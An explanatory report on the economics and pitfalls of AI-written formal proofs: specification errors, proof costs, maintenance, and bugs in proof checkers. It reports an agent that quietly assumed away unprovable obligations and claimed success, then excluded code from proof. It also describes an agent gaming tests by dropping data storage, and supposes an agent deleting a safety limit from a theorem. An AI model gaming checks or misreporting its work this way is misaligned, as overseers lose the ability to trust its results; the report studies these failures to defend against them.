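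Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed 34 papers published between 2022 and April 2026 on using language models for formal modelling and for related diagrams of software. Sixteen reported strong or promising results and five reported weak ones. The models usually produced valid syntax but often failed to capture the meaning of the system. Most experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, only two used a GPT-5 model, and many relied on small, hand-picked examples, so the review is poor evidence about current models. It also found that several studies checked only whether the model's output compiled, and this finding is less likely to be out of date.

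That check misses the most dangerous mistakes. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that got 89.5% of its Lean versions of graduate-level statements to compile, although only 60.5% meant the same as the originals. They also show how a mistranslation can make a false claim provable. A benchmark called FaithformBench gave a translation model this deliberately wrong step:

> if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51

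The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The model translated the step into Lean but declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic an "if … then" statement whose condition is never true counts as true whatever follows. The translated step therefore has a valid proof, although the original step is false. Every specially trained translation model in the benchmark made silent changes of this kind, and the models that were best at translating correct statements made the most.

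### Modelling the program and its surroundings

A proof about real software also needs a model of the program and of whatever the program runs on. AI can write these models quickly, but a plausible model may describe a different system. Tolmach and Klaus report that when researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ specification of Etcd, a widely used database, Claude wrote essentially the textbook version of the Raft protocol that Etcd implements. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. In another case, the code replaced a server's old vote with its new one, while the model kept both. Specifications by the leading AI models scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the code.

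A mechanical translator avoids this by applying fixed rules, so correcting one rule corrects every program translated with it. OSS-Verify, the system behind the proofs about 123 libraries, works this way. People wrote its models of the processor and Linux once, and the system used them for every library. Sharing the models reduced the work per program more than faster drafting could have.

Some assumptions about a system's environment, such as what an attacker can do, cannot be derived mechanically. *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (anoni.net, 2026) assumes that the attacker can control the network and the servers and may steal one party's entire state, but that both parties hold each other's genuine identity keys from the start. Someone has to decide whether the assumption about keys is reasonable, which depends on how people use Signal.

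### The Prover Is the Judge

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes agents writing the specifications, code and proofs for security software in Ada/SPARK. Tobias Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, supervised first GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8. The agent started from a standard or a description in ordinary language, wrote tests, contracts and code, ran the checks, and revised until they passed. After each project it also updated a file of advice for the next one. Philipp gave strategic hints and reviewed the results but wrote no code, contracts or proofs for the agents' modules.

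The collection has 77,700 lines and 49,280 proof obligations (separate conditions to prove), all of them proved:

| Component | Lines | Obligations | What the proofs establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | 33,100 | 34,820 | Functional correctness for the SHA-2 and SHA-3 hashes, AES and X25519; no run-time errors in the rest |
| Certificate authority | 17,300 | 2,696 | Functional correctness for reading its data formats; mostly no run-time errors elsewhere |
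| Secure web connections and chat client | 15,000 | 3,496 | No run-time errors |
| VPN key exchange | 6,700 | 2,039 | No run-time errors |
| SSH (remote login) | 3,800 | 1,190 | No run-time errors |
| Hash map | 1,800 | 5,039 | Functional correctness |

A person wrote the hash map and its specification, so the agents wrote about 75,900 lines. The hash map has nearly three obligations per line, while SSH has about one for every three lines. Much of that difference comes from how much each specification demands, so the total obligation count is a poor measure of assurance. No component has a proof that its protocol is secure.

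Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less work than comparable verification by hand, based on one component, the post-quantum key exchange FrodoKEM. A junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write a comparable implementation and prove that it had no run-time errors. Supervising the agent took about six hours, a ratio of 40. Including the time spent reviewing and building up the file of advice lowered the ratio to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison "illustrative only", and it leaves out the cost of running the models, about €150 in total for FrodoKEM and two other projects.

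The comparison also reveals little about specifications, because the saving was in code and proof. The programming language defines what a run-time error is, so neither the developer nor the agent had to state formally what FrodoKEM should compute.

The missing specification let an error through. FrodoKEM stores a message by packing a few bits into each of a list of numbers. The agent's code always packed two bits into each, which is right for the smallest version of FrodoKEM and wrong for the larger ones. Every proof succeeded, and the code matched the official test values for the smallest version. Only the test values for the larger versions exposed the error.

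The SSH code had a similar defect. After the opening handshake, both computers derive their encryption keys by hashing four items in a fixed order. The standard and the agent's code differed:

> standard: hash(K, H, X, session)
>
> agent: hash(K, X, H, session)

K is the shared secret, H is a hash of the handshake, and X is a letter that makes each key different. All the proofs succeeded because none of them mentioned the order of these values. The handshake also appeared to work, since it depends only on H. The first encrypted message then failed against OpenSSH, the standard implementation. Two copies of the agent's program would have communicated without trouble, so finding the mistake required testing against independently written software.

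Philipp also caught the agent reducing what had to be proved. When it could not prove some obligations for another post-quantum scheme, it inserted a command that makes the verifier assume a fact, and reported success. After he banned this use of the command, the agent excluded whole stretches of code from proof. He couldn't ban that outright, because some code, such as network access, legitimately lies outside SPARK. Human reviewers therefore still have to check what an agent has left out of a proof as well as what it has proved.

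### What people had to read for Signal

For Signal, DeepMind had researchers and AI models write the security goals together in Lean. Human experts reviewed each goal, and the proving agents could then work only towards the approved text. In the paper *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) count about 26,000 lines of trusted text and 6.5 million lines of proof, a ratio of 1 to 250. Roughly 18,000 of the trusted lines are specifications and definitions, and 8,000 describe what the processor's instructions do.

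If a careful expert reads 100 lines an hour, the trusted text would take 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks. The proof would take about 37 years, but nobody has to read it because the checker verifies it. Reading the trusted text is affordable for a protocol that protects a very large number of people, but it is a serious expense for ordinary software.

According to the reports, agents also flagged about 1% of the proof for people to look at. If that means 1% of the lines, it is about 65,000 lines, more than twice the 26,000 lines of trusted text, so the two figures must measure different things. Reading the flagged parts may help people steer the agents, but the theorem's meaning depends on the trusted text.

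Reviewing those lines takes judgement as well as time. According to one theorem, after an attacker steals the current keys, later messages become safe again as long as the attacker does not actively interfere with the next key update. A reviewer has to know that this condition reflects a limit of Signal's design, rather than an assumption added to make the proof easier. Another theorem covers Signal's newest method of changing keys, which should also allow recovery from attackers with quantum computers. The theorem establishes only that the new method is no weaker than the old one, but someone who read its title without its conditions could easily think it proved more.

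### Specifying less

A generic property such as "never crashes" means the same for every program, so nobody has to write a new specification for each one. This is why Anthropic and Theorem could generate the statements for 123 libraries automatically. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) applies another generic property, memory safety, to parts of a compression library. But generic properties give only limited assurance, since Philipp's faulty FrodoKEM and SSH code both satisfied one.

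A simple program can also serve as the specification for a fast one, as in Amazon's storage checks and its policy language Cedar. The engineer then states only that the two programs always give the same answer. Programmers can read and run such a specification. Yang and colleagues found that specifications with runnable parts were shorter, easier to read and much easier to prove things about.

Alastair Donaldson of Imperial College London wants to use this approach on the software that runs AI models. Donaldson (2026) notes that such software is unusual among large systems because it has a clean specification: a language model's next word is a well-defined mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. The fast version of the software processes many users' requests together and reuses earlier results, and the proof would show that these optimizations never change the answer.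 Someone must still decide how large a difference is acceptable, because computer arithmetic rounds, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum.

Philipp would like standards bodies to publish formal specifications alongside their prose. Every implementer could then use the same reviewed specification, and the transposed SSH fields would have made a proof fail.

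Large proofs also contain thousands of specifications that nobody needs to trust. In the xv6 kernel proof, every function has its own, and agents freely edited them. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* explains that readers don't have to trust most of them. If a function's specification is too strong for its code, the function's own proof fails. If it is too weak for its callers, their proofs fail. Only the top-level theorem and the definitions it uses can be wrong without any proof failing. The loop invariants in the sorting example don't need to be trusted either, for the same reason.

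Agents therefore save specification work inside a proof. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, an agent that received the outer contracts and a trusted library and wrote all the internal specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours, for $466.99. Its developers add that if an agent may also write the outer specifications, the verifier's approval does not show that the proved claim is the intended one. The liblzma project was stricter and did not let its proving agents change any definition or lemma statement. If a goal could not be proved, the agent had to explain why and propose one fix, and a person decided what to do. This rule takes more of people's time but catches an agent that tries to make its own task easier.

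### Testing a specification

People can test a specification much as they test a program. Donaldson argues that AI-written proofs make reviewing and fuzzing specifications more important than ever. Several methods are cheap enough for routine use:

- **Run examples through it.** The COINS method needs only a description and some right and wrong outputs, with no finished program.
- **Plant faults.** Engineers break the program on purpose and check that the proof becomes impossible. DeepMind did this with two old Signal bugs. A specification that still accepts the broken program is too weak.
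- **Look for impossible conditions.** Asking for one concrete case that meets all of a theorem's assumptions would have exposed the false step about 3^x, because there is none.
- **Compare the model with the program.** AWS did this for Cedar, and Tolmach and Klaus recommend it where a full proof of the translation would cost too much.
- **Use independent versions.** Philipp suggests that several agents each work from the same standard and that engineers then compare their code and tests.

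AI reduces the effort that all five take, because agents are good at generating test cases and faulty programs. But a test helps only if its expected answer is right. Philipp warns that an agent that writes both the code and the tests can build the same wrong assumption into each, and that separate agents may share a misreading if their training data contained it.

### Is specification now the bottleneck?

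AI has lowered P, the cost of the proof in the break-even inequality, so S, the cost of the specification, now makes up more of the remaining cost. Even if S had not fallen at all, a company that once paid for both would now pay for little more than S. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) forecast that AI would take formal verification mainstream. He expected the difficulty to shift to specification, but still thought the economics would change completely.

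The usual reply to the bottleneck argument is that models can both draft and criticise specifications. They can already draft them, but Tolmach and Klaus cite a study that found errors in specifications models wrote for the Rust verifier Verus. Some left out assumptions about the input, some accepted wrong outputs and some rejected correct ones. When other models judged the specifications, they missed a quarter of these failures.

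A model judge that catches three-quarters of the mistakes is useful, and a second, equally good judge whose errors were independent of the first's would cut the share missed to a sixteenth. But judges trained on similar data probably miss similar mistakes. And as long as some mistakes get through, a person who has to vouch for the specification must read all of it, because nothing marks the lines the judges got wrong. So model judges improve a specification more than they shorten its review.

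How much time AI saves experts overall is still unknown. One paper in Newcomb and Ochoa's review found that a model drew system diagrams at least as good as those of master's students, in far less time, but this result also covers only drafting. The relevant figure for S is how many hours an expert needs, with and without a model, to reach a specification they would sign. Newcomb and Ochoa call for user studies of these tools in industry, which could measure those hours.

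## What do AI-written proofs cost to produce and maintain?

In December 2025 Martin Kleppmann predicted that cheap proofs would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He argued that it wasn't already there because, for most systems, proofs cost more than the expected cost of the bugs they would remove. He guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. AI models could already write them with expert guidance, and he expected them to manage without it in a few years. He also thought AI would increase demand for proofs, because a company could accept AI-written code without reading it if it came with a proof.

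In the break-even inequality, S + P + M < L + T, this is a forecast about P, the cost of producing the proof. Verification will save most companies money only if the cost of maintenance (M) also falls, the specification (S) stays affordable, and bugs cost them enough to justify these expenses. Kleppmann thinks a specification is far quicker to write than a handwritten proof, and he expects culture to be the last obstacle. He doesn't discuss what happens to a proof when the code changes.

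### Hours saved and lines written

According to several reports, agents save a lot of expert time. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* lists some of these reports. A Microsoft research team used AI models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures in F* within weeks, producing more than 100,000 lines of proof. The researcher Ilya Sergey used AI assistants to write a 39,000-line Lean proof about Move, a programming language for blockchains, in less than a month.

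Theorem, Anthropic's partner in the proofs about 123 libraries, reports the largest saving in labor. In February 2026 it published a verified translation from Rocq to Lean of all 1,276 statements in the textbook *Logical Foundations*. People spent about two days on it, and Theorem estimates that doing it by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years, about 350 times as long. The textbook was already formalized in Rocq, and new systems take more supervision. For the xv6 kernel, the researchers planned the work in detail, designed the intermediate layers with the agents and wrote prompts about three times as long as the paper describing the work, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*.

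The proofs themselves are enormous:

| Project | Program | Lines of proof | Lines per instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Verify, typical program | 18,000 RISC-V instructions | about 600,000 | 33 |
| xv6 kernel | 8,725 RISC-V instructions | about 1.6 million | 183 |

The OSS-Verify figures come from OpenNET. The xv6 proof has more lines per line of source code than the OSS-Verify proofs, partly because it covers eight cores, interrupts and power failures, whereas the OSS-Verify programs are single-threaded. xv6 took about 240 lines of proof per line of source code. seL4 took 23 by Kleppmann's count, or 27 counting only the C that its proof covers, although that proof was about C, not machine code. Nobody has to read these lines, so their number matters mainly for the cost of writing and rechecking them.

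Much of the proof could serve more than one program. OSS-Verify compiles each library together with the C runtime code it needs, so a proof about the whole program has to deal with start-up, memory allocation and copying before it reaches anything specific to the library. If proving this shared part costs *A* and each program's own part costs *B*, then *N* programs cost:

> without reuse: *N* × (*A* + *B*)
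>
> with reuse: *A* + *N* × *B*

If the shared part makes up 80% of the work on a single program, reusing it across 239 programs would cut the total work to about a fifth. Leip aims for the same reduction with glibc on x86. Reuse also concentrates maintenance, because a new version of the runtime code affects every proof that relies on it.

### The 10,000-line component again

In the break-even example, proving a 10,000-line component would cost $4.5 million at seL4's actual rate and $1.4 million for an experienced team. In the xv6 project, agents took 102 days to prove 6,657 lines of C and assembly. At that pace, 10,000 lines would take 153 days.

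The other input is the price of the models. The agent CryptoProver produced its cryptographic proofs in 11.4 hours for $466.99, or about $41 an hour. At that rate, an agent running around the clock for 153 days would cost about $150,000. A specialist on $200,000 a year who supervised it throughout would cost another $84,000. The table also includes a more expensive version, with three specialists and five agents.

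| Basis | People | Models | Total | Damage at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, actual effort | $4.5 million | none | $4.5 million | $90 million |
| seL4, estimate for a repeat | $1.4 million | none | $1.4 million | $28 million |
| xv6 pace, three specialists, five agents | $250,000 | $750,000 | $1 million | $20 million |
| xv6 pace, one specialist, one agent | $84,000 | $150,000 | $235,000 | $4.7 million |

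As before, the last column assumes a 5% chance that a serious bug would get through without the proof. The two new rows also depend on these assumptions:

- The component is as easy to verify as xv6. Fast commercial code would probably take longer.
- Cost grows in proportion to size. seL4's records suggest that proof effort grows faster than that.
- The hourly price of one cryptographic job holds for months of other work.
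- The agents finish. An abandoned proof costs money and guarantees nothing, though it may expose bugs.
- The specification, maintenance and savings on testing are all left out.

The estimate is rough, and the last two rows show that heavy use of agents could cost nearly as much as an experienced human team. Even the more expensive version, though, costs less than a quarter of what the original seL4 proof would. Philipp's figures for Ada/SPARK, where supervision took 20 to 40 times less work than proof by hand, suggest that simpler properties might need even less of people's time.

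In one of the earlier examples, a vendor faced an expected loss of $1 million, because it would pay only a tenth of the damage that a bug did to its customers. A $235,000 proof is a good investment for that vendor, unlike one that costs $4.5 million, even if customers never make it pay for more of the damage.

AI also affects L, the loss that a proof prevents, because the proof competes with the next cheapest way to find bugs. Anthropic notes that AI can now easily find bugs and exploit them. L rises if attackers use such tools, but falls if the vendor uses them first. Theorem itself is working on a cheaper alternative to proof, called fractional proof decomposition. Random testing normally takes about a thousand times as many tests to find a bug that affects one input in a billion as to find one that affects one in a million. With Theorem's technique, the computation grows with the logarithm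 of the bug's rarity, so it would increase by only about half.

Proof still finds some bugs that models miss. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes several that Claude Opus 4.8 overlooked in Monad, a blockchain whose code the company is verifying.

### Why a small edit breaks a proof

Selection sort shows what maintenance involves. In the version proved correct, the loop ran until *k*, the number of sorted elements, reached *n*, the length of the array. A programmer notices that the last pass does nothing, because the only element left is already in place, and stops the loop at *k* = *n* − 1. The program still sorts correctly, but the proof fails at its last step because clause 2 of the invariant now establishes only that the first *n* − 1 elements are in order. The repair is to add that, by clause 3, none of them is larger than the last element.

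The same edit can also introduce a bug. If *n* is an unsigned integer and the array is empty, *n* − 1 wraps around to a huge number and the loop runs far past the end of the array. The proof then fails because the program is wrong, so the programmer should fix the code rather than the proof.

Next, someone rewrites the sort to fill the array from the right, moving the largest remaining element into place each time. The specification hasn't changed, but clauses 2 and 3 are now false. The proof needs their mirror images, and every step that used the old clauses needs redoing. Finally, a customer asks for descending order, which changes the specification.

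When a proof fails, an agent has to work out whether the proof is out of date, the code is wrong or the requirement has changed. It can often settle the first two questions by running the program, but the third depends on what people want.

Some proofs break for reasons unrelated to their argument. Leonardo de Moura created the SMT solver Z3, which caught thousands of defects at Microsoft. But according to slides from Lean (2026), proofs about whole programs were too brittle with Z3, because minor edits to the code disrupted the solver's search. That experience led de Moura to start the Lean project in 2013. Proofs about machine code can break even when no one has edited the source, because a new compiler version can assign different registers and move every address, which changes the program that the theorem is about.

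### Repairing proofs automatically

Researchers were working on automatic proof repair before language models could write proofs. Starting in 2018, Talia Ringer and colleagues built repair tools for Rocq. When an engineer fixes one broken proof by hand, the first tool can extract the change and apply it to other proofs that broke in the same way. A later tool handles changes to data structures. Once the engineer shows that the old and new structures are equivalent, the tool converts the existing proofs from one to the other.

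These tools work when the change follows a pattern that their designers anticipated. They could help someone who swapped one representation of a list for another, but not the programmer who reversed the direction of the sort, because that proof needs a new argument. An agent isn't limited to anticipated patterns, because it can read the error message, inspect the old proof and try a fix. The 96-hour CertiRocq proof was partly this kind of work, since Claude started from the researcher's earlier proof of a similar compiler pass.

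Microsoft's rewrite of its SymCrypt library in Rust, announced in 2025, shows how to arrange code and proof so that less breaks. The engineers write ordinary Rust, and the Aeneas tool translates it into Lean, where proof specialists work on it. A Rust function that changes an array in place becomes a Lean function that takes the old array and returns a new one. This is safe because Rust's type rules stop two parts of a program from changing the same memory at once. The proofs therefore don't need a model of memory, which accounted for many of seL4's invariants.

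When an engineer rewrites a function to make it faster, the tool translates the new version. The theorem stays the same because it compares the function with the published standard. Only the function's own proof needs work, since proofs about the functions that call it rely on its theorem, not its code. Engineers don't have to write code that suits the proof, as seL4's designers had to, but users have to trust the translator and the Rust compiler.

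### Regenerating instead of repairing

Teams had good reason to keep a proof that took years to write, but if an agent can write a new one overnight, they can keep just the specification and regenerate the code and proof from it.

Verified Garbage (2026) is a cryptographic library by long-time maintainers of widely used ones. They had models write formal specifications of the cryptographic algorithms and of six processor instruction sets, then reviewed the specifications by hand. The other AI-written parts need no review. Agents write each algorithm in assembly for each processor, and prove in Lean that the code matches the specification and that its running time does not depend on secret data. The agents can then keep rewriting the assembly to make it faster, but each version needs a new proof before it is accepted. The library covers every algorithm that Python's main cryptographic package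 uses.

Here the proof permits changes that would otherwise be reckless. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, makes the same argument about AI coding in general. He describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed the tests. In contrast, lean-zip, a compression program written in Lean, has a proof of this property:

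> for every input *x* and every compression setting *s*: decompress(compress(*x*, *s*)) = *x*

An agent can optimise the program freely without losing a customer's data. But a program that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy this formula, and would be very fast. An agent rewarded only for speed could abandon compression, as the other agent abandoned storage, so the team would also have to measure output size.

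Agents can also rewrite the program along with the proof. As part of the work with Theorem, Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python and proved in the deductive verifier Verus that it follows CPython's behaviour. According to OpenNET, the researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both interpreters, and 99.95% gave the same result. The remaining 850 or so were known edge cases. Persuading users that these edge cases don't matter to them may be the expensive part of such a replacement.

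Regenerating proofs is affordable only if it is done selectively. If the company with the 10,000-line component rewrites a fifth of it every year, redoing the same share of the proof costs about $47,000 at the cheapest rate in the table, compared with $900,000 by hand. Regenerating the whole proof for four releases a year would cost $940,000, more than updating a fifth of it by hand. A small change can also disturb far more than its share of the proof, as reply capabilities did in seL4.

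OSS-Verify's generated specifications also reduce upkeep. When the library changes, developers don't have to write a new theorem statement, because it comes from a harness they already maintain. Lim and colleagues propose a harness that models every legal use of the library, which gives a stronger theorem but is one more thing to maintain. They used a procedure to generate these harnesses and checked them by hand, and someone would have to repeat that check whenever the library's interface changed.

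### The time it takes to recheck

The kernel also has to check each new proof, and recheck old ones when the code or tools they depend on change. If Rocq checks 100 lines a second on one processor core, a 600,000-line proof takes 1 hour and 40 minutes, and all 180 million lines of the OSS-Verify proofs take 500 hours. Renting that much computing time costs tens of dollars, far less than writing the proofs.

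The delay is a bigger problem. Most developers expect to know within minutes whether a change is acceptable, so a proof that takes two hours to check will either hold them up or have to run overnight. The 239 proofs are separate, so 239 cores could check them in parallel, but a single long proof is harder to divide. Splitting it into modules helps, because the kernel then rechecks only the modules that depend on the change. However, an agent working towards one theorem is unlikely to design such modules unless its instructions require it.

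### Lean Squad and continuous verification

Software teams run their tests automatically after each change, and seL4's engineers check their proofs the same way. Lean Squad, from GitHub's research group, tries to automate the rest of the work. It is an agentic workflow, a set of written instructions that GitHub runs automatically with an AI agent. Syme (2026) writes in *Lean Squad* that the agent studies a codebase, chooses what to verify, writes specifications and proves theorems in Lean, with almost no human involvement. On three real codebases, it produced more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone's autopilot.

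The bugs are better evidence than the number of theorems, 1,200, because many of those theorems could be unimportant. The agent wrote the specifications as well as the proofs, and no person had to agree that the theorems described what the autopilot should do.

This becomes more serious when such a workflow runs for a long time. Suppose a developer accidentally removes the limit on how steeply the drone may tilt, and a theorem about the limit fails. An agent with permission to edit both proof and specification can make the failure disappear by deleting the limit from the theorem. Every check then passes, even though the limit is now missing from both the code and the specification. A safer arrangement would let the agent change proofs freely but require a person to approve any change to a top-level theorem. That person would have to review each change in requirements, but not ordinary rewrites,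 which are far more common in mature code.

### Months of changes or a single run

Most of the evidence about AI-written proofs concerns producing them once:

| Evidence | Period | Changes to the code |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | since 2009 | New features, optimisations and processors, with people repairing the proofs |
| SymCrypt | since 2025 | Engineers keep rewriting the library while specialists prove it |
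| Monad | since early 2025 | Verification of the riskiest parts of a blockchain's code |
| xv6 | 102 days | One construction, which exposed 11 bugs in the kernel |
| Signal | 4 weeks | None; the proof covers one unmodified version |
| OSS-Verify | a few weeks | Patches that the agent itself wrote |
| CertiRocq pass | 96 hours | None |

The seL4 figures cover real maintenance, but people did the work. SymCrypt and Monad come closest to what a company would want to know, since both involve real products over more than a year. However, Category Labs writes mainly about the bugs it found and ways to make Monad simpler and faster, rather than the cost of keeping a proof up to date.

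OSS-Verify's patches are weaker evidence about maintenance than they seem. Claude proved theorems about hundreds of slightly altered programs, but the original theorem was false in those cases, so there was no finished proof to repair. The agent also chose the changes itself. Verified Garbage has the same limitation, because its agents constantly rewrite code but under specifications that rarely change.

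A direct measurement would be easy to set up because open-source projects publish their whole history. Researchers could take a library from the OSS-Verify collection, start from the proof of a year-old version, and have an agent update the proof for each later change in order. They would record the cost of running the model and the hours of human help for each change, how often the theorem had to change, and how often the agent gave up. Those figures would let them estimate M, at least for proofs that a program never crashes.

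## How can software with a checked proof still fail?

A proof covers only what its theorem states, even if AI agents repair the proof after every change. A verified program can still fail because of a mistake in its trusted computing base, the parts the proof assumes are correct, from the code that reads a file to the proof checker. Researchers have found mistakes in almost every part of this base, and in 2026 AI models sped up the search.

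### The code around the proof

IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar are research systems that keep copies of data on several servers and have machine-checked proofs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found in them over more than eight months. Two were in specifications and three in verification tools. The other eleven were in or around the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk.

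Verdi's server, for example, saves a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events. The shim emptied the old snapshot file before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between those steps lost the data. The developers had assumed that saving happens all at once or not at all.

Another Verdi bug let a client inject commands. The server used spaces and newlines to separate commands but didn't escape them in a client's own text. A client could therefore ask for a value under a name that contained a newline and a second request. The server answered both requests but the client expected one answer, so each later request received the reply to the one before it.

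One crash in Verdi came from proved code. When a server fell behind, the leader called a recursive function to list the entries that server had missed. With more than 500,000 entries missing, the function used up the stack, the memory set aside for function calls. The proof did not cover memory use.

Fonseca and colleagues then wrote tests for the boundary between the proved and unproved parts, and these tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs. That boundary is usually only a few hundred lines long, so testing it takes little work.

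The same pattern turned up in 2026 in lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents wrote and proved in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how Claude attacked it with 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up early on code it knew to be verified. In 105 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It found two ways to crash the program, both through the part that unpacks ZIP archives, which has no theorems.

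The header of a ZIP file states how many bytes to read, and lean-zip passed this number to Lean's runtime (the support code that every compiled Lean program includes) without checking it. The runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records before it reserves memory. For the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around:

> 24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which a 64-bit register stores as 23

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and told the system to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this. If the header stated a slightly smaller but still absurd size, the program ran out of memory and stopped. The ordinary unzip program compares the stated size with the size of the file, which would have prevented both failures.

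The overflow was in every version of Lean 4 up to that point. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes between checking a proof, which requires trusting only the checkers, and running verified Lean code, which requires trusting more. lean-zip's theorem was true, but running the program also required trusting the runtime, which contained the overflow.

### When the checker is wrong

The Collatz conjecture predicts that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof in Lean. The disproof was invalid, but both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust, accepted it.

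*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to the kernel's treatment of nested data types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of trees. The kernel translates such a definition into a simpler one and checks the result. If a parameter of the type did not appear in any of the stored data, the translation dropped it, and the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it. An ill-formed expression there could lead to a proof of "False", from which every statement follows.

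The Lean 4 kernel bug could have let through any theorem, including one that a cipher is secure or that a brake controller always responds. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used it to prove 0 = 1 with the strictest checking on and no axioms reported. An exploit had to run its own code inside Lean and send the definition straight to the kernel, because Lean's front end catches the ill-formed expression. The bug was therefore very unlikely to invalidate an honest proof by accident, but a malicious dependency could have exploited it, as could an AI agent willing to do anything to finish its task. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to.

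Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False" and reported it on 28 July. An hour later, Lean's developers had a fix that makes the kernel check the parameters it used to drop. They released it in Lean 4.32.2 (2026). Anyone who relies on Lean proofs from an untrusted source should recheck them with a patched kernel. Brossard points out that this would include proofs submitted as certification evidence.

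Nanoda had failed for a different reason. It inspected the hidden expression but didn't verify the name of one type inside it. Its developers had fixed this a week earlier, but an older copy had accepted the disproof. A forger therefore needed two unrelated bugs and an expression that exploited both.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worth much. He wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (30 July 2026) that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported that an OpenAI security model had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. That is good evidence for a second checker, although Lean's release notes describe another kernel bug whose bogus proof nanoda also accepted. A third checker, lean4lean, probably would have rejected that proof.

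Paulson would prefer smaller kernels. Isabelle builds recursive data types outside its kernel, from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in that construction cannot produce a false theorem. He adds that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

Lean's developers decided to verify a kernel. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that if con-leche accepts a set of definitions and theorems, they have a model in set theory, so "False" cannot be among them. This is somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime, like the one that lean-zip exposed, could also make con-leche misbehave. Breitner therefore used AI to produce a second version in Rust, con-ron, with a proof that it follows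 the same algorithm. The Rust compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's.

Programs around the kernel can also report a false success. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's output at the line that counted errors. Notices of solver crashes came after that line, so when the solver crashed, the tool passed every program, even one that asserted something false. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, September 2026) showed Lean's check marks next to a nonsensical short proof of the theorem. The cause was a bug in a function for cutting up text, and the kernel's logic was sound.

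### Reading a proof that an AI wrote

Even when a proof checker is correct, the reader still has to find out what it has checked. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) proposes asking of any Lean proof, especially one by an AI, whether the formal statement matches the claim in ordinary language, whether the code compiles, whether the proof rests only on accepted axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof.

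Software can answer all but the matching question. A Lean command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, and Lean's manual names three as harmless. If anything in the proof relies on a placeholder, the list includes an entry called sorryAx. Sonny, in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, tried the checks on small files that all build successfully. Five of them appear to prove 2 + 2 = 5, and one proves that 1 is prime:

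| Trick | Axiom list | Second kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Declare 2 + 2 = 5 as an axiom | Shows the extra axiom | Refuses it |
| Leave a placeholder instead of a proof | Shows sorryAx | Refuses it |
| Switch off the kernel's check | Nothing suspicious | Rejects the proof |
| Use a number system that contains only 0 | Nothing suspicious | Accepts |
| Give "+" a new meaning | Nothing suspicious | Accepts |
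| Define "prime" without requiring at least 2 | Nothing suspicious | Accepts |

The last three proofs are valid. In a number system with a single element, 2 + 2 equals 5, and only someone who reads the definitions will notice that the system isn't the usual one.

Real statements depend on many more definitions than these. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them.

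People also overstate what a file proves. OpenAI published Lean code for 290 theorems in autumn 2026, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the main theorem of the paper it accompanies. OpenAI did not claim that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume so. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small website that asked the four questions about its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, yet 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

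Compiling a proof can also be difficult. When Anthropic asked the Xena Project's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he had to borrow a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of RAM.

### A wrong formula in a verified library

Human experts also leave placeholders and write faulty definitions. The company Cryspen has verified parts of Libcrux, its Rust cryptographic library, in F*. In February 2026 Symbolic Software, a security services firm, publicly reported a series of defects in Libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs.

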